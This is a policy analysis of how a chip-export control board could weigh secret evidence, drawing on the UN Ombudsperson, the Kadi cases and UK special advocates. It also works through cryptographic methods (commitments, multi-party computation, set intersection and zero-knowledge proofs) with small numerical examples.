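Board members voting on a claim based on secret evidence could rely on the staff's judgement or have someone they trust read the file. Courts and the UN have tried both approaches for decades. For claims about numbers and lists, board members could also use cryptography, which can let one party check a fact about data that another party keeps secret. These methods are widely used commercially, but governments have barely tested them in arms control or export control.

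### A neutral staff and the UN Ombudsperson

If the staff are to judge the evidence for the board, they should report how likely they think the diversion is and how much of the case would remain without the secret material. The board needs to know the second because the staff could call a diversion "likely" based on their own inspection or on a single informant.

Governors could check how often the staff's past ratings proved right. Suppose the staff had rated 20 suspected diversions "80% likely" and searches had since settled all of them. About 16 should have turned out to be real. If only 10 were, governors would have good reason to discount the next rating, because accurate 80% ratings would produce 10 or fewer real diversions only about 3 times in 1,000. A board might need years to collect 20 cases, though, and it could not count cases that nobody searched.

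The staff who collected the evidence are also poorly placed to judge it. The UN separated the two jobs in its sanctions against Al-Qaida and Islamic State, which freeze assets and ban travel. Governments propose names, often on the basis of intelligence, and a committee of the 15 Security Council members decides. In December 2009 the Council added a neutral Ombudsperson, to whom people on the list can appeal. According to the UN, the Ombudsperson gathers information from the person and the relevant states, then sends the committee a report with the main arguments. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council.

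The UN Ombudsperson (2021) reports that the office had received 93 cases by early 2021, and that most of the concluded cases had ended in removal from the list. Individuals acting alone brought 85 of the 93 cases, and petitioners had a lawyer in 53.

Access to secret evidence has been much harder to get. The UN Ombudsperson (2016) reported one formal agreement, with Austria, and 16 less formal arrangements for seeing classified or confidential material. Canada later became the 17th. Nearly all of these countries are Western, and none is in Africa, Asia or the Middle East, although many of the people on the list lived there. Even a state with an arrangement can decline to open a particular file, so the office has to keep asking. In one reporting period, it sent 37 requests for information in six cases.

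The state that proposed the name, or the person's home state, may ask for the Ombudsperson's report, and the committee can release a redacted version. It approved all five requests in one period and all three in a later one. A chip board could copy this rule and give Malaysia a redacted report whenever the evaluator examines a Malaysian company.

The office also depends heavily on one person. When an Ombudsperson resigned in December 2021, the office hurried two reports to the committee before he left (UN Ombudsperson, 2021). His successor was Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia. Malanjum told the committee that the post's structure and contract did not fully guarantee its independence, but that nobody had ever tried to influence his work (UN Ombudsperson, 2023). Malanjum's appointment is a useful precedent for chips, because Malaysia is one of the importing states that American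 licensing rules now single out.

### The gist and the Kadi judgments

A neutral evaluator reassures the board but does little for the accused, who still needs to know the allegations to answer them. The most important test of this problem was the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN committee put him on its list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets as a result.

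In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. The authorities had given him neither the evidence against him nor the reasons for listing him, according to the court's press release on a later ruling (Carter-Ruck, 2013). The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could repair its procedure. *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* (Diritti Comparati) recounts that the UN committee then allowed Kadi to receive a narrative summary of its reasons. The European Commission sent him the summary, considered his reply and kept him on the list.

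The court annulled that decision too, in July 2013. It compared each reason with Kadi's answers and found no evidence to substantiate any of the reasons. A lower court had faulted the Commission for withholding evidence, but the Commission held only the UN's summary, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). Where the authorities cannot produce more, judges must decide "solely on the material which has been disclosed to them" (judgment quoted in Courthouse News). Nearly every EU government had supported the sanctions in court.

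The Kadi cases established that an accused person must at least receive reasons, and they put pressure on the Security Council to create the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson's review led the UN committee to remove Kadi from its sanctions list in October 2012, nine months before the final judgment. But his assets had been frozen for about 11 years, and the judges never saw the intelligence, so they never learned whether it was sound.

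An importing state could face the Commission's problem. If a chip board told Malaysia to stop deliveries to a company in Kuala Lumpur and the company sued, the government might have only the Secretariat's summary to show the judge. A court that reasoned as the EU court did would throw out the order. Suppliers of intelligence therefore have a practical reason to release more than a conclusion.

Britain has gone furthest in working out how much to release. In 2009 its highest court ruled in the AF case that a terrorism suspect under a control order, a form of house arrest, must be told enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions. By February 2010 the government had abandoned two of the three control orders in the case and was still defending the third, according to evidence a lawyer in such cases gave to Parliament, reproduced in Worthington's *Control Orders*.

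Those two dropped orders show a drawback of requiring a gist. The government may have dropped them because the evidence was weak or because it would rather lose the case than expose a source, and outsiders could not tell which. *Closed Trials and Secret Allegations* finds that British courts later read the European human rights ruling behind AF in two irreconcilable ways, so it remained unclear when the government owed a gist.

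For the tip about 2,000 chips, a workable gist might be "Between March and June, most of the AI servers you bought left the country." The company could answer that by showing the servers or the receipts for storing them. "You may have broken export rules" would be too vague to answer, and "an employee saw the servers loaded on 14 May" could identify the employee. If the originator refused to release even the first gist, the board should not cut off supply because of the tip, though the supplier state could still refuse licences under its own law.

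### Cleared lawyers and cleared examiners

Britain also lets barristers with security clearance, called special advocates, see secret evidence and argue for the person excluded from it. In a closed material procedure, the government relies on evidence it does not show the other party, and a special advocate reduces the unfairness, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021). Parliament introduced special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security and extended the procedure to ordinary civil cases in 2013.

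After reading the secret file, a special advocate generally cannot speak to the excluded person about the case without the court's permission. The advocate can challenge weak reasoning or an unreliable source, but cannot ask the person, "Were you in Karachi that week?" *Secret Justice* (2021), on the UK Human Rights Blog, introduced a joint account of these difficulties that 33 special advocates sent to an official review that year.

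The law required the review as soon as practicable after June 2018, but the government did not appoint Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, to conduct it until February 2021. He finished within the year, and the government published his report in November 2022, with 20 recommendations, some of them urgent. The government responded that the procedure properly balanced open justice against national security. *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024), written by one of the advocates, described the system as in "melt-down". The method depends on the government to fund it and keep it running, even though the government is usually the opponent in the case.

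Cleared examiners would review secret evidence on the board's behalf, as special advocates do for litigants. Importing states could nominate engineers, accountants or former judges, and the Secretariat would vet them. They would read the complete case file in a secure room and tell the governors whether the evidence supports the finding, partly supports it, does not support it, or is not enough to tell. If examiners from Brazil and India both said the evidence supported the finding, a Thai governor would have an independent reason to believe it, which an American briefing could not provide.

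An intelligence service would want to reject particular examiners, much as a state may reject particular IAEA inspectors. With no limit on rejections, it would reject the best examiners. A cap of one or two rejections per case would be a reasonable compromise, but some services would then withhold their tips. Examiners would also need fixed terms, and salaries paid by the control body, so that a minister at home could not punish them for an unwelcome answer.

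The largest limitation is what the examiners could read. The staff may know only who supplied a tip and how confident the supplier is in it. An examiner who reads the same file can check the reasoning based on the tip but not the informant's reliability. The European Commission had a similar problem with Kadi.

### Sealing a declaration to open later

Cryptography is more useful for checking declarations, order books and registers than for assessing an informant, which it can't do either. The simplest tool is a hash commitment, which uses a hash function to turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make two files with the same fingerprint.

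Suppose an importing state writes a page on each of its 40 data centres, adds a long random number to each page and gives the Secretariat the pages' fingerprints. The random number is essential because, if a page contained only a chip count between 0 and 100,000, anyone with its fingerprint could compute the fingerprints of all 100,001 possible counts on a laptop and see which one matched.

Inspectors later choose 10 pages at random. The state hands them over, the inspectors recompute the fingerprints, and then they visit the sites. If four of the 40 pages were false, the chance that the inspectors would pick none of them is

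(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

They would therefore open at least one false page 70% of the time, and the state could not correct a false page after learning which pages they had chosen. The Secretariat would not hold a list of the 40 sites, so no one could steal the list from it.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a similar scheme for arms control in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018). A state would commit to a complete declaration of its sites and weapons at the start, then reveal the sensitive parts in stages as inspections and diplomacy advanced together. The scheme was meant to help states that refuse to declare anything because they fear giving away militarily useful information too early. Iran has made much the same argument about its bombed sites.

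A commitment cannot reveal a 41st data centre that the state left off its list. Inspectors would still need a satellite picture, a customs record or an informant to find it. But if they found the site, the state could not claim that it had been on the list all along.

An intelligence service could also make a cryptographic commitment to a tip before a search and reveal part of the tip afterwards, to show that nobody had rewritten it to fit the findings. A fingerprint of the papers that the IAEA withheld from Iran would have shown whether anyone changed them later, but not who wrote them.

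### Adding figures that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. In the earlier example, four chipmakers each have an output figure in thousands of wafers a month. An importing state, a supplier state and the Secretariat each run one computer. Each firm splits its figure into three numbers, one for each computer. Two are random, and the firm chooses the third so that the three add up to its figure when the ten-thousands digit of the sum is dropped.

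| Firm | Its secret figure | Sent to computer 1 | Sent to computer 2 | Sent to computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 3,417 | 8,250 | 9,233 |
| B | 60 | 5,102 | 1,944 | 3,014 |
| C | 30 | 7,688 | 4,071 | 8,271 |
| D | 10 | 2,906 | 6,333 | 771 |
| Sum, ignoring ten-thousands | | 9,113 | 598 | 1,289 |

Each computer publishes only its own sum. The three sums add up to 11,000, and dropping the ten-thousands digit leaves 1,000, the correct total. Any two of the computers together hold only random numbers, so a firm's figure is safe unless all three operators collude. An importing state that ran one of the computers would not have to rely on the Secretariat for the total, although it would need extra checks to detect whether another operator had altered its own sum.

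A rival can still estimate the largest contributor's output by subtracting its own from the total. The computers could apply the p-percent rule to the secret figures first and release nothing if the total failed. They could also release only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether reported sales fall more than 10% short of capacity. Someone would have to limit the number of questions, because ten such answers are enough to identify one number among 1,024 possibilities.

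The computers also cannot verify that A really makes 900. If A entered 700, the total would be wrong, but every check in the calculation would still pass.

### Matching serial numbers

Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. A seller could use it to learn how many of its exported chips appear in a data centre's register, while the data centre kept its other suppliers' chips secret.

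One version uses encryption that gives the same result whichever side applies it first. In a toy example, the two sides first turn each chip's serial number into a small number. The seller's three chips become 2, 3 and 4, and the data centre's three become 3, 4 and 6. The seller picks 3 as its secret power, and the data centre picks 5. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23 at each step of their arithmetic.

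1. The seller raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends 8, 4 and 18.
2. The data centre raises those to the power 5 and returns 16, 12 and 3.
3. The data centre raises its own numbers to the power 5 and sends 13, 12 and 2.
4. The seller raises those to the power 3 and gets 12, 3 and 8.

The results 12 and 3 appear on both final lists, so two of the seller's chips are in the register and its first chip is missing. The seller also learns that the data centre has one chip from elsewhere, but not which one. With numbers this small anyone could guess the powers, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or equivalent methods.

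If the data centre returned the seller's numbers in shuffled order, the seller would learn only how many chips were missing. That might suit a board, which needs the count, but customs officers would need the serial numbers to search for the missing chips.

A dishonest party could enter every plausible serial number and learn the other side's whole list, so someone would have to certify each list or limit its length. Smugglers could also defeat the method by swapping labels. A register compiled from the labels that the Super Micro defendants allegedly swapped would have matched the export records perfectly.

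### Proving that a chip is the right chip

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines zero-knowledge proofs as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. These proofs could deal with the sticker problem if each chip contained a secret number that nobody could read out.

Suppose a chip's secret is 7. The maker publishes 2 to the power 7, which leaves 13 after dividing by 23, and the registry lists the chip under 13. To prove its identity, the chip picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2 to the power 4, which is 16. The inspector replies with a random question between 0 and 10, say 3. The chip answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. The inspector then checks that two results agree:

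- 2³ = 8
- 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which leaves 8 after dividing by 23

The inspector never learns the secret number, 7, because the random number, 4, hides it. A counterfeiter without the secret can prepare for only one of the 11 possible questions in each round, so the chance of passing five rounds is 1 in 161,051. Real chips would use far larger numbers and need only one round.

A smuggler could still forward the inspector's question to the real chip in another country and relay the chip's reply. Timing the reply, as in chip location reports, would limit how far away the chip could be.

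The same family of methods can show that a number is below a limit. A data centre that rents 412 Nvidia H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies could prove that its committed figure is under the American licensing limit of roughly 760, without disclosing the 412. Some proofs need no back-and-forth with the verifier, so the operator could produce one file that all 35 governors could check on their own computers.

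### What people use and what researchers propose

Businesses and public bodies have used all four methods on real data, mostly for purposes far from arms control.

| Method | Example in use | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | Public logs that let browsers check websites' certificates | Billions of certificates |
| Secure multi-party computation | Danish auction of sugar-beet contracts, 2008 | About 1,200 farmers; about half an hour of computing |
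| Secure multi-party computation | Boston survey of pay by sex and race, 2017 | More than 100 employers |
| Private set intersection | Google's check for stolen passwords, 2019 | About 21 million logins in the first month |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Private payments in the cryptocurrency Zcash, since 2016 | Continuous public use |

The Danish auction is the closest to a chip board's problem. Farmers did not want the country's only sugar company to see their bids, so the company, the growers' association and a research project each ran one of three computers. A capacity total would need much simpler arithmetic than the auction did, but persuading TSMC to enter its figures would be harder than the arithmetic.

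For AI, the best-documented trial used a different tool, a secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer that can certify which program it ran. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic put a model and a set of biology questions into an enclave. Both sides had to approve the code, and the test took under two hours. But the model, GPT-2 from 2019, and the questions were both public, so no secrets were at stake. American firms also make most enclaves, so an importing state would have to trust those firms.

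*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training a language model. The proof covers only a single pass through the finished model, so the computation it requires does not grow with the number of training steps. The system handled models about a hundred times larger than the largest handled by the earlier systems it was compared with, and took less time than those systems needed for one training step of a much smaller model. But because the proof covers only the finished model, it does not show a chip-control board how many chips trained the model or where they were.

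Another line of work records what the chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that provides raw evidence of how a cluster uses its computing power. It does not cover preventing undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues propose a more complete framework, which requires a state to account for all its large-scale AI computing, so that none is left over for a forbidden use. They count computing power because they consider this less intrusive than tracking electricity. The framework can rule out forbidden use only if every claim in it is true, including the claim that there are no other chips.

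Finding the other chips still depends mostly on ordinary records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term and trade data analysis as possible now. Importing states could do this analysis without anyone's permission, because much customs data is public. A government that doubted a secret finding about its companies could check whether the trade figures were consistent with it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews tracking and inspection methods but assesses only their technical feasibility, leaving out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would decide whether Malaysia or Brazil accepted the methods.

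Nuclear researchers have worked on this kind of proposal the longest. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system of cryptographic declarations meant to complement other verification methods. It also notes that physical zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design, often need specialised hardware and allow only limited, one-time measurements.

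### If the cryptography fails

A board that collected commitments and proofs this year would depend on their mathematics for decades, which became a practical worry at the end of 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that three US agencies warned on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies would not publish their methods.

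Those weaknesses are unrelated to the attack that Anthropic published on 30 November on lattice cryptography, which underlies several standards meant to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found the attack hopelessly impractical against the current standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. But the panel expected the attack to improve and encouraged users to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remained confident in its standards and urged a faster move to them. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advised users of the new standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed switch could do more harm than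 the attack.

The four methods would fail in different ways. The matching example is secure only while it is too hard to work out a secret power. A large quantum computer could do that, and anyone who had kept the exchanged numbers could then recover the lists. Many zero-knowledge proofs, including the one in *zkLLMPoT*, use related mathematics. A break would generally let cheaters forge new proofs, but it would not reveal the secrets behind old ones. The three-way split of the wafer figures does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, but firms would send the pieces over encrypted links, and a spy who stored all three could read them once the encryption failed. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

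Designers of commitments can choose whether a future break of the hash function would expose a state's sites or let the state open its commitment dishonestly. Making the random number on each page much longer than the fingerprint protects the sites, because a huge number of different pages could have produced the same fingerprint and even unlimited computing power would not reveal the right one. The Secretariat could reduce the remaining risk of dishonest opening by collecting fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions from the start. Storing an encrypted copy of the whole list would be much more dangerous, because a thief could copy it now and read it in ten years.

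Only a small circle of people can say which systems the December warnings concern. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the newer standards rest on different mathematics, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older methods for exchanging keys and signing messages rather than in hash functions. No official has confirmed this. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the public has only "analysis and breadcrumbs" and that those who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy.

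Governments were thus asked to act on a claim whose evidence they could not see. Britain was better placed than most. Its cyber agency's technology chief said the discovery was new and valid, and that the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A close ally's confirmation has some value, but it would reassure an importing state less than confirmation from its own cleared examiner. The agencies could also have published a fingerprint of the full technical description on 2 December. Once the description was safe to release, anyone could have checked that it was the one the agencies had on that date.
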